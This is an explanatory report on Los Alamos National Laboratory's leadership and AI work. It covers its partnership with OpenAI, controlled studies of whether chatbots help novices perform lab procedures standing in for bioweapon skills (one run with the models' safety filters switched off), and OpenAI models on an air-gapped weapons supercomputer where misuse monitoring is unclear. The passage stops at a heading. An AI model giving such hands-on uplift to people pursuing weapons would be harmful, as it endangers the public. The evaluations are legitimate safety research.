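# Los Alamos National Laboratory: its leaders, its work with OpenAI and its testing of AI models

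## The laboratory, its director and the people who run its AI work

Los Alamos National Laboratory is a US government research laboratory in northern New Mexico. Scientists built the first atomic bomb there during the Second World War, and the laboratory still designs nuclear weapons, maintains the ones in service and makes some of their parts. It is one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and, with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, one of its three weapons laboratories. It is also a partner of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The two worked together on an experiment with novices in a biology laboratory, and since 2025 OpenAI's models have run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network.

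Los Alamos National Laboratory has "18,000+ people", according to its home page. Its economic report for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, gives a lower figure of 16,487 employees because it leaves out contractors, the Albuquerque Journal reported. The annual budget was $5.28 billion, according to the laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). The appropriation rose to $5.5 billion for 2026, a figure the deputy director for operations gave local councillors, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Deputy Director Of Operations Mark Davis Briefs County Council*. Most of the money pays for weapons work. *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, a chart by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, puts nuclear weapons at about $6 billion of the $7 billion requested for fiscal 2027, or 86 per cent.

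The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Its warheads have aged since, and the laboratory has to vouch that they would still work. It does this with computer simulation and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. At one Los Alamos site, giant X-ray machines make high-speed films of mock weapon materials as they implode, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, told a public meeting in January 2025 that the supercomputers do the modelling and simulation "so that we can certify our deterrent without testing", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Budgets, AI, cows and space among topics covered* (2025). The laboratory therefore had very large computers, and people who knew how to run them, before large AI models needed the same kind of chips. Hewlett Packard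 Enterprise will build two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, around Nvidia's chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

The Department of Energy oversees Los Alamos through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Brandon Williams heads the NNSA and is also the department's under secretary for nuclear security, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). The NNSA hires a contractor, Triad National Security, LLC, to run the laboratory. Mason is both director of the laboratory and president of Triad, so he is in charge of the science and also answers to the government for the contract. In January 2026, Williams chose Charles Ball to lead the NNSA's part of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for speeding up science with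 AI, according to *Charles Ball appointed head of AI, Genesis Mission at NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

### Thom Mason

Mason ran large scientific facilities before he came to Los Alamos. According to his official biography, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Thomas (Thom) Mason*, he earned a doctorate in experimental condensed matter physics at McMaster University in Canada, did research at Bell Labs and at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, and taught at the University of Toronto. He then spent 19 years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. There he was associate director for the Spallation Neutron Source, an accelerator that produces neutrons for studying materials, and he directed the whole laboratory for a decade. He left for Battelle, where he oversaw the governance and strategy of the six national laboratories it runs or helps to run. He has directed Los Alamos since November 2018.

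Mason talks about AI in public as a builder of big instruments might, in terms of machines, electric power and how much science the country gets for its money. At a town hall on 3 December 2025, he said that Venado had turned out to be well suited to OpenAI's models because it has the Nvidia processors that AI work needs and is also good at simulation, according to Laskey in *At LANL AI Is The Future*. He said that the Genesis Mission could be what people remember about the laboratory in 80 years. He described a closed loop in which AI helps scientists come up with hypotheses, which they then test by computation and on the laboratories' instruments. The programme aims to double the productivity of the country's research spending within ten years, and of the Department of Energy's own within five. Government and industry together spend about 3.5 per cent of gross domestic product on research,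 Mason said, and he hopes to get the scientific benefit of 7 per cent from it.

Mason has so far offered little by which to measure progress toward this goal. Laskey reported that he spoke of strong results from Venado, but the example was of something AI could do, which was to help design molecules that carry a radioactive isotope to a cancer cell. He was more specific about electricity, saying that Los Alamos was running short of power for its computers and needed both a new line from Santa Fe and a better distribution system on site. The Albuquerque Journal's *Three takeaways from the Los Alamos National Laboratory 'State of Lab'* noted that some community leaders and environmental advocates oppose the 14-mile line because it might harm wildlife and cultural sites.

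Mason said that Los Alamos and the United States are probably a bit ahead of the rest of the world in AI, with China the likely exception. He also drew a parallel with the early history of computing. Los Alamos made some of the first computers in its own electronics shops and later bought the first machines that companies sold. He told the same meeting that the national laboratories are now a very small part of the computer industry but drove it at the beginning. He thinks AI "has that same potential", the Albuquerque Journal reported. The parallel is loose, because Los Alamos had computers before there was a computer industry, whereas its most capable language models come from a company that built them without the laboratory.

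### Who is responsible for AI

Los Alamos National Laboratory splits responsibility for its AI work between its science and weapons sides, with no single person in charge, going by its *Leadership and Governance*.

J. Patrick Fitch, the deputy director for science, technology and engineering, oversees four directorates: physical sciences; chemical, earth and life sciences; global security; and simulation, computing and theory. Mark Chadwick heads the directorate for simulation, computing and theory, which makes him the senior manager closest to AI research. Aric Hagberg and Aimee Hungerford led the Computing and Artificial Intelligence Division as of February 2026. A separate High-Performance Computing Division manages the supercomputers.

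Nick Generous leads the new Office of Biology and Biotechnology, which organises biological work across the laboratory's missions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The experiment that Los Alamos and OpenAI ran with novices was in biology. Generous also co-wrote a paper on AI and national security with the AI official Jason Pruet.

Charles Nakhleh became deputy director for weapons on 1 April 2026, succeeding Robert Webster, who retired. His four directorates cover weapons physics, weapons engineering, weapons production and plutonium infrastructure, and amount to about $6 billion, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Charlie Nakhleh selected as deputy Laboratory director for Weapons* (2026). The weapons side of the laboratory includes the National Security AI Office, which coordinates the laboratory's AI work for security missions.

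The clearest description of that office is in a 2025 job advertisement for its head, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Senior Director National Security Artificial Intelligence (NSAI) (Senior Director)*. The post reports to the deputy director for weapons and is the most senior one for AI strategy in national security. Most of the work is with outside organizations. The director deals with the Departments of Energy and Defense, the intelligence agencies and industry, is the counterpart of the AI leads at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, and guides the laboratory's position on AI services in classified settings. Someone else handles day-to-day execution, perhaps a chief data officer in Chadwick's directorate. Triad appoints the director, but the NNSA must find the candidate suitable and the federal government decides on the security clearance.

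The laboratory's public pages do not show who holds the post now. Its August 2026 factsheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, lists the office among the laboratory's strengths but does not name its head, and the leadership page has no entry for the office.

### Jason Pruet's case for public AI

The office's founding director was Jason Pruet, a physicist. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, an interview published in the laboratory's magazine on 31 March 2025 (Dickman, 2025), he said that five years earlier he had thought of AI as one more valuable tool and would not have argued for government investment on the present scale. He changed his mind because of large models, and traced the shift to a 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He said that transformers get better as they get bigger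 and can handle text, images and equations within one system. He pointed to recent advances in generating hypotheses, in mathematics, in biological design and in complex physics simulations, and said that the field had more or less run out of benchmarks on which people still beat AI.

Pruet compared AI to the industrial revolution, arguing that machines took over manual labour then and are taking over cognitive labour now. If that is right, AI changes every activity that depends on thinking, which is why he no longer considered it just another tool. He admitted that his argument had a gap, because nobody can predict what a model will do with ten times more computing power, and specialists therefore disagree about whether progress is near its limit or still at an early stage. Pruet thought it would not slow soon. When Dickman asked how this made him feel, he said he felt "like we're behind."

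Pruet wanted the government to pay for infrastructure that researchers outside the big companies could use. His model was the settlement after the Second World War associated with Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who made the case for permanent federal support of research. Los Alamos needed universities, which could not afford particle accelerators, so the Atomic Energy Commission paid for the machines. Pruet saw the same problem in AI. A typical university might have 50 or 100 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, while Venado has 2,500. Los Alamos was already sharing that capacity with the University of California, the University of Michigan and others. He accepted that government has to work with industry, which is far ahead and spends far more, but warned that leaving AI entirely to private companies could produce "a very different country".

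He was ambivalent about international competition. He thought AI might give some nations a decisive advantage, and he described how China's government launched a national AI strategy within months of May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie. Yet he was "increasingly uncomfortable viewing this through the lens of a traditional arms race", because the risks might be manageable only through new international agreements. The laboratory's publicity contains none of this doubt. Its August 2026 factsheet refers to "a pivotal race to gain advantage" and to keeping the United States at the front of it.

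Pruet has since gone to OpenAI. In the company's February 2026 newsletter, *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Josh Achiam introduced himself as the new chief futurist and named Pruet as his partner in studying how AI will change the world. The newsletter doesn't give Pruet's starting date, but he probably moved in 2025, since he was still running the Los Alamos office at the end of that March and the laboratory was advertising the job by August. Achiam had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company had just disbanded, moving its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

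Pruet's move to OpenAI is relevant to how much weight his statements deserve. He was the official Los Alamos National Laboratory quoted when it announced the agreement to put OpenAI's models on Venado, and he praised what they would make possible. Within about a year he was working for OpenAI. He has done his later work there, including a paper on AI and international security with Achiam and other colleagues.

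### The AI Technology Laboratory and the Genesis Mission

In February 2026 Chadwick, Hagberg and Hungerford cut the ribbon on the Artificial Intelligence Technology Laboratory, a shared workspace where AI specialists sit with scientists from other fields. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How the Artificial Intelligence Technology Lab at Los Alamos will spark innovation* (2026) lists the new lab's first tasks as building AI tools for simulation and prediction, building models for particular scientific fields, and training staff to use them. The lab houses the AI for Mission project, or ArtIMis. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the statistician Earl Lawrence has led the project, with a team of more than 100 data scientists. Lawrence hopes to speed up science broadly, but has also spoken of "scary parts of this technology" that Los Alamos understands better than most.

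Outside money for such work now comes through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. The mission centres on a platform that will connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experimental facilities and data with AI systems. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the mission's first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE picks 278 projects for the Genesis Mission*.

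Los Alamos leads seven and has a part in 19 more, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026), which gives no dollar amounts. The seven are:

- an autonomous AI system for qualifying nuclear fuel;
- a way of training models to turn scientific problems into computer code;
- a model of how fractures develop in the Earth's upper crust;
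- predictions of how long structural materials will last in fusion plants;
- a decision-support system meant to help double the energy recovered from underground;
- ArchEvolve, an agentic AI system for "deep co-design";
- a generative model that uses ocean and ice conditions to improve water prediction.

None of these titles mentions weapons. The awards are first-phase, and the teams still have to find out whether AI speeds up the research.

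In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission to solve. The science journalist Sarah Scoles, writing in Scientific American, found that seven of them concern nuclear weapons and national security, although most public descriptions of the programme stress science. Three of the seven involve detecting and responding to nuclear or radiological attacks, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting signs of proliferation. The other four concern the US arsenal. AI would search the archive of old weapons tests and experiments, help to schedule and steer new experiments, assist safety planning at production sites, and connect the people who design weapons more closely with those who make them.

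The Department of Energy says it made the selection because these are national priorities where AI, computing and data can speed up discovery, strengthen US competitiveness and bring measurable benefits. In that statement, it writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" where most people would write AI. The label spread through the government in 2026. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that the White House has a "Super Intelligence Force", and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Super Intelligence* applies the term even to ordinary machine learning. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the official label doesn't imply that level of capability.

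Seven challenges out of 26, a little over a quarter, are not enough to show a hidden purpose, since national security was one of the programme's three declared aims from the start, alongside energy and discovery science. The military use is explicit in the Los Alamos National Laboratory factsheet, which proposes to build "frontier-class AI models" from the laboratory's data, including weapons-test data, and to speed up every phase of weapons design, experiment and production.

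Scoles also reports the views of Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Lawrence Livermore. He thinks the department is a sensible home for a large AI research programme, but says that much of the other science on the list has military uses too, and that faster biology could also reveal a way to make a bioweapon. He wants some of the money to go to countermeasures and cybersecurity. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told Scientific American that nobody is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but he worries that people will treat AI as an oracle when they have to judge whether an attack is under way. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and the department's headquarters did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

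## The experiment with OpenAI on novices in a biology laboratory

### The plan of July 2024

On 10 July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint test of whether a chatbot helps people do hands-on biology. The test would cover GPT-4o, which takes in images and speech as well as text, and a real-time voice system that OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI (2024), experts and novices would carry out standard laboratory procedures, such as growing cells or putting foreign DNA into an organism. These procedures were safe substitutes for more complex ones that could help someone make a weapon.

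The aim was to measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than similar people can do without it. A chatbot that explains a procedure perfectly provides no uplift if novices do just as well with a search engine. Studies of this kind therefore usually compare people who have a chatbot and the internet with people who have only the internet.

Until then, researchers had mostly measured uplift with written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two such studies. OpenAI tested how accurately 100 people could work out how to make a biological threat, and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, too small to be statistically significant. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans drawn up with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how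 viable they were.

Written tests do not measure manual skill. OpenAI gave the example of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. A person can know that an experiment needs it, and even write down the steps, yet fail with a real sample. Biologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, and people normally acquire it over years of laboratory work. Lack of this skill is one of the main things that stop a novice from making a biological weapon, because the other barriers are low. Governments can control nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but the raw materials of a biological weapon occur in nature and much of the equipment is for sale.

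The two partners described the plan differently. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only testing experts, although it cited the danger from non-experts as a reason for the work. But the first experiment was for novices from the start. It would help someone without training in molecular biology get *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*. Nick Generous, then a deputy group leader at the laboratory, told Axios that the researchers wanted to identify any risks and reduce them before they became a problem. A new AI risk group at Los Alamos would lead the work.

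### What the participants did

The results came out 17 months later in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The pilot study had ten participants, all Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical samples. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and five to use only the internet. They encouraged the ChatGPT group to use "deep research", a mode in which the model searches the web at length and writes up what it finds.

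All participants had the same task, which took about three days. On the first day, they put a ring of DNA carrying the gene for proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin, into harmless *E. coli*. On the second, they grew the altered bacteria and switched the gene on. On the third, they collected the cells, and laboratory staff then used mass spectrometry to look for proinsulin. The researchers supplied the DNA, chemicals and equipment but no protocol, so participants had to find or work out the method themselves. They worked separately and under observation. A technician had already checked that the task worked with the materials provided.

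Unlike the study OpenAI had announced, this one included no experts, and the model communicated in text instead of through voice and video. The researchers had begun with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, because they expected untrained people to do better with spoken and visual help. But volunteers found it distracting. Some complained that it interrupted with questions too often, that its voice annoyed them, or that they couldn't get the camera to show their workspace properly. Most ended up following the text.

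The multimodal version also gave bad advice about equipment. It kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none, which the researchers came to call the "red-button" problem. A University of Virginia commentator pointed out in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) that such mistakes can waste hours in a laboratory and may push a novice into unsafe improvisation. The problem seemed to go away with ChatGPT o1, but participants complained that o1's answers were too long and that sifting through them slowed the work.

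The researchers don't think this rules out voice and video. Their interface was less polished than the public ones, and they gave volunteers only general instructions on how to use it. They expect that a laboratory assistant for unskilled people will eventually need both voice and video.

### What ten people can show

Four of the five internet users and all five ChatGPT users passed the first day. On the second day, one of the four remaining internet users passed, compared with three of the five ChatGPT users. Everyone who reached the third day finished it.

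| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Two-sided p, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Protein confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |

Participants who failed could try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one internet user succeeded on the second attempt, but their table shows two, which is the number needed to reach their reported total of three out of five. One of the two has no first-day result for the second attempt and seems to have resumed at day two, which may explain the lower count. One person in each group completed every step but had no detectable proinsulin. If only participants with detectable proinsulin count as successes, the groups differ by one person.

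The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results. Four of the ten participants finished on the first attempt, three in the ChatGPT group and one in the internet group. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten. The four split evenly in 100 of them, three to one in another 100 (50 in favor of each group), and all fall in the same group in the last 10. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least as uneven as the real one in 110 cases out of 210, or slightly more than half the time (p ≈ 0.52).

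With five people in each group, p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the groups differ by at least four people, for instance none of five against four of five. The pilot could therefore have detected only a very large effect. Its result is compatible both with no uplift and with a tripling like the one in the raw first-attempt numbers.

Los Alamos has described the result more strongly in its publicity than the researchers do in the paper. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary published five months before the paper, the findings show ways in which AI can uplift novices in complex experiments, for good or harmful purposes. In the paper, the researchers write only that the results "are consistent with skills-based uplift occurring". The summary also describes the participants learning to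 purify insulin, whereas the task in the paper ended with collecting the cells.

Another weakness, besides the experiment's size, was the help that participants received. An expert helped those who got stuck, and anyone who reached a dead end received brief guidance before trying again. Letting each participant get as far as possible was a sensible way to find out where people struggle, but it made the two groups harder to compare. Internet users who got advice from a biologist were no longer relying on the internet alone. ChatGPT users sometimes got help with writing a prompt, which a novice at home would not have had. The published results don't show which group the help favoured.

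The task was also too easy. To detect uplift, a study needs a task that few or no people in the control group can complete, but three of the five completed this one within two attempts. The researchers call this low resolving power, but caution that the help they gave makes it hard to say how difficult the task was. They think finding a task that is both hard enough and realistic would take a huge number of trial runs, so they suggest making an ordinary task harder instead, by cutting the time or giving people incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples.

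### Mechanism or size of effect

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing that studies of uplift should not aim for statistical significance. People differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, they write, and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer detailed records of what each person did at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes. Such records could show where a safeguard would work. For example, they noticed that novices depended on the model for instructions about specific machines, and suggest that a model might refuse to give those instructions. They haven't tested this, and refusing would also hinder students with an honest reason to ask.

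The researchers are right that watching people closely can teach a lot. A few volunteers were enough to expose the red-button problem, which a written test would probably have missed. But a government or company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know roughly how much the model helps, and it can't estimate that from detailed notes on ten people. The researchers accept some of this. They recommend larger studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where uplift occurs, followed by cheaper computer-based tests based on the findings. Their rule of thumb for sample size also requires large numbers, since the group with the AI system should be about as big as one divided by the chance that a would-be attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up, that is 100 people.

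The pilot was fairly independent of OpenAI, whose product it tested. Los Alamos paid for it from its own research funds, and the researchers declared no conflict of interest beyond the access to ChatGPT that OpenAI provided. They thanked two OpenAI employees for technical help.

### A trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. Most of the team work at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that had the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and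 Google, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

The trial avoided several of the pilot's problems. Nobody helped participants with the science. They received a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and had to work out the rest. Assessors didn't know which group the samples came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance. The work was also much harder. The three core tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The DNA task had five steps, one of which, getting DNA into *E. coli*, had been the first day's work at Los Alamos.

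Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters, and with models multiplying them by about two and a half. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as the researchers explain in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

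The models seem to have helped a little with smaller steps. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that a novice with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but excludes the threefold advantage in the pilot's first attempts. However, the tasks and conditions differed too much for one study to refute the other.

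Even 153 participants were too few. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside experts were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the result by 77 forecasters and specialists. Their median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the group with models. The virologists among them were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent.

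Some of the participants' behaviour fits what the Los Alamos researchers had seen. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model to spot what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. Novices may learn a technique better by watching someone do it. Between the second week and the eighth, belief in the models fell among participants who had them and rose among those who did not.

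### Why the models did better on paper

The same generation of models helped novices far more when the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had worked without them.

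This study also has limits. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, switching between working with models and without them, while 47 people with technical training typically did one long coding problem each. A few participants found some of the questions online. Still, the lower end of the interval is well above one, so the uplift is unlikely to be due to chance. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that people didn't know how to use them well or rejected their correct answers.

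One study measured the accuracy of answers and the other measured the completion of a long chain of physical work, so together they do not show that models are about four times as useful for written questions as for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. The contrast does support OpenAI's original reason for going to Los Alamos, since a good score on written biology is little indication of whether a novice can do the work by hand.

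Lack of manual skill may not be the whole explanation, however. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND, re-examined the conversations and notebooks of the 2025 trial to see how the group with models had handled the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set by reading sequences, which should suit a language model. The original analysis had credited 56 people with choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

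That is a success rate of 41 per cent among people who had a workable plan, compared with 16 per cent for the whole group. The models had often given bad advice. Some of the people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41 per cent is probably an overestimate. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift.

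Newer models have since overtaken all those tested in these studies. ChatGPT o1 was already old when the Los Alamos paper came out, and the two larger studies used models from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices with 2026 models, though Active Site says it will repeat its trial. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to one of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies released four new frontier models while participants were still in the laboratory. The co-author proposes running such trials every six months to check the quicker written tests that companies can use on each new model.

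Once their forecasters knew the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat of the experiment in 2026 would find. The median forecast was that 7 per cent of the people with AI models would complete the core tasks, barely more than in 2025. The forecasters answered before anyone had published the analysis of the models' mistakes.

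## OpenAI models on a classified supercomputer

In January 2025, almost a year before the results of the biology pilot came out, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a larger project to run OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer. By August, one of the models was running there on a classified network. The project was not set up as an experiment, so there is no control group to compare the users with. Most public information about it comes from the partners' own announcements, and much of the rest comes from a journalist who visited in January 2026.

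### Venado's move to a closed network

Venado opened in April 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, and added 920 chips that have only ordinary processors. In August 2025 Venado was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026, ranks it 22nd and puts its speed at around 10 exaflops, or ten quintillion calculations a second. That speed must be for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models can use, since a machine that reached it on the standard test would rank far higher.

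In Venado's first year, researchers used it for unclassified science, including work on disease treatment, power grid resilience and how materials fail. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mark Chadwick, who heads its computing directorate, said the laboratory had always planned to move the machine to its secure network and did so quickly because AI was advancing so fast. The move cut off some ongoing research projects, Vox reported.

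The agreement with OpenAI dates from 30 January 2025. OpenAI would work with Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, to install o1 or another "o-series" reasoning model, which scientists at all three weapons laboratories would share. OpenAI announced the deal at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

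It is less clear when Venado changed networks. Vox dates the move to August 2025, after a period of general scientific use. But on 8 May the laboratory said the move was already under way, and at the end of August it said only that the move had happened "earlier this year". The transfer may have taken several months.

On 28 August 2025 the laboratory announced that o3, a successor to o1, was running on Venado for national security research. Mason called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The NNSA (2025) published almost the same text the same day but referred only to "o-series" models.

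### What hosting the model involves

ChatGPT normally runs in data centres that users reach over the internet. The computers at Los Alamos have no connection to the wider internet, so the model had to be brought to the laboratory. According to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that a computer needs to run it. Staff at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia type their questions at their desks, much as they would with the public chatbot.

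Because the weights are on Venado, scientists can ask about classified work without sending anything to an outside company's servers. Sandia National Laboratories had earlier set up its own copy of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to its *SandiaAI chat*.

OpenAI and Los Alamos did not say in their announcements who can read the questions staff ask the model on Venado, or whether anyone keeps a record of them. OpenAI promised help from safety researchers with security clearances, but did not say whether those researchers would see how people used the model.

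The partners also did not explain how the models are updated. OpenAI can change the public ChatGPT at any time, but it can't reach a machine that is cut off from the internet. A newer model presumably needs another delivery by hand or some other controlled transfer, so scientists using the classified system may have an older model than the public does. The isolation protects the laboratory's secrets, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to notice misuse or fix a fault.

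It is also unclear what the model has learned from the laboratory's own data. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and Vox describes the records as training data for AI that can help keep the arsenal working. This might mean that someone has retrained OpenAI's model on them, that the laboratory uses them to train other models, or that staff simply give o3 documents to read. A retrained model can retain parts of its training data, in which case its weights would also be secret and could not safely go back to OpenAI.

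The chatbot cannot access at least some of the laboratory's data. Gary Grider, the director for high-performance computing, showed Vox reporter Joshua Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes that hold nuclear information so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

### What scientists do with it

In their January 2025 announcements, OpenAI and the laboratory listed almost identical aims: treating disease, developing energy, protecting the power grid, detecting biological and cyber threats, and understanding basic physics. By August the laboratory had narrowed these aims to national security. It said Venado would be used to study how plutonium ages, which affects how long the cores of existing warheads will last, and to ensure effective guardrails against biological threats.

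Both are plans for the whole machine, and Venado simulates how weapons behave as well as running a chatbot. Grider told Vox that his staff can give a simulated weapon any "disease" they choose and then watch how it explodes under many conditions. Los Alamos was doing this kind of physics simulation long before language models existed, so a good result from Venado is not necessarily a success for OpenAI's software.

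Keating came closest to describing daily use, although the laboratory did not let him question the model himself. Grider said demand was overwhelming from the start, adding, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Researchers talked about using AI to generate hypotheses, such as new compounds or materials to test, and several mentioned heat-resistant materials for fusion reactors. Grider hopes AI will take over writing code.

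Mike Lang, whom Vox identifies as director of the National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could search the laboratory's restricted data for ways to improve weapons as well as keep them working. He asked whether Los Alamos could make a high explosive that does not go off when dropped, or one without toxic ingredients, and whether some components could be cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture. He did not claim that a model had already found such an explosive or component.

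Earl Lawrence, the office's chief scientist, said that the laboratory would have to be deliberate about how it trains the next generation, because junior researchers have traditionally learned their craft by doing the routine work that AI can now do faster.

### How staff see the risks

The people Keating met were calm about AI. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, said he has no "p(doom)", Silicon Valley's term for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. He doubted that most of his colleagues had one and could not remember ever discussing it. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". Some compared people who fear AI with the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

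*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, cites these remarks as evidence that at least some of the people bringing advanced AI into military work do not seem worried about catastrophic risk, though van der Weij was unsure what to conclude from them. A few interviews on an official visit are weak evidence of what a workforce of 18,000 thinks. The remarks are also calmer than some that Pruet and Lawrence have made elsewhere.

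Still, some of what Keating heard was less reassuring than the speakers' manner. Fairchild said that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy early on, and that governments could control uranium and plutonium, whereas everybody can follow AI and much of the work is open. If he is right, AI will be harder to contain than nuclear weapons were. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computing division, said that for the first time on a really big scale the laboratory was "not in a leadership role". It has to adapt to technology that private companies developed for other customers. Lang, like Pruet, thought it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race.

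The article discloses that Vox Media has a commercial agreement with OpenAI, and Keating produced it in partnership with the Outrider Foundation. He nonetheless reports the views of both the laboratory's staff and its critics.

### What usage figures can show

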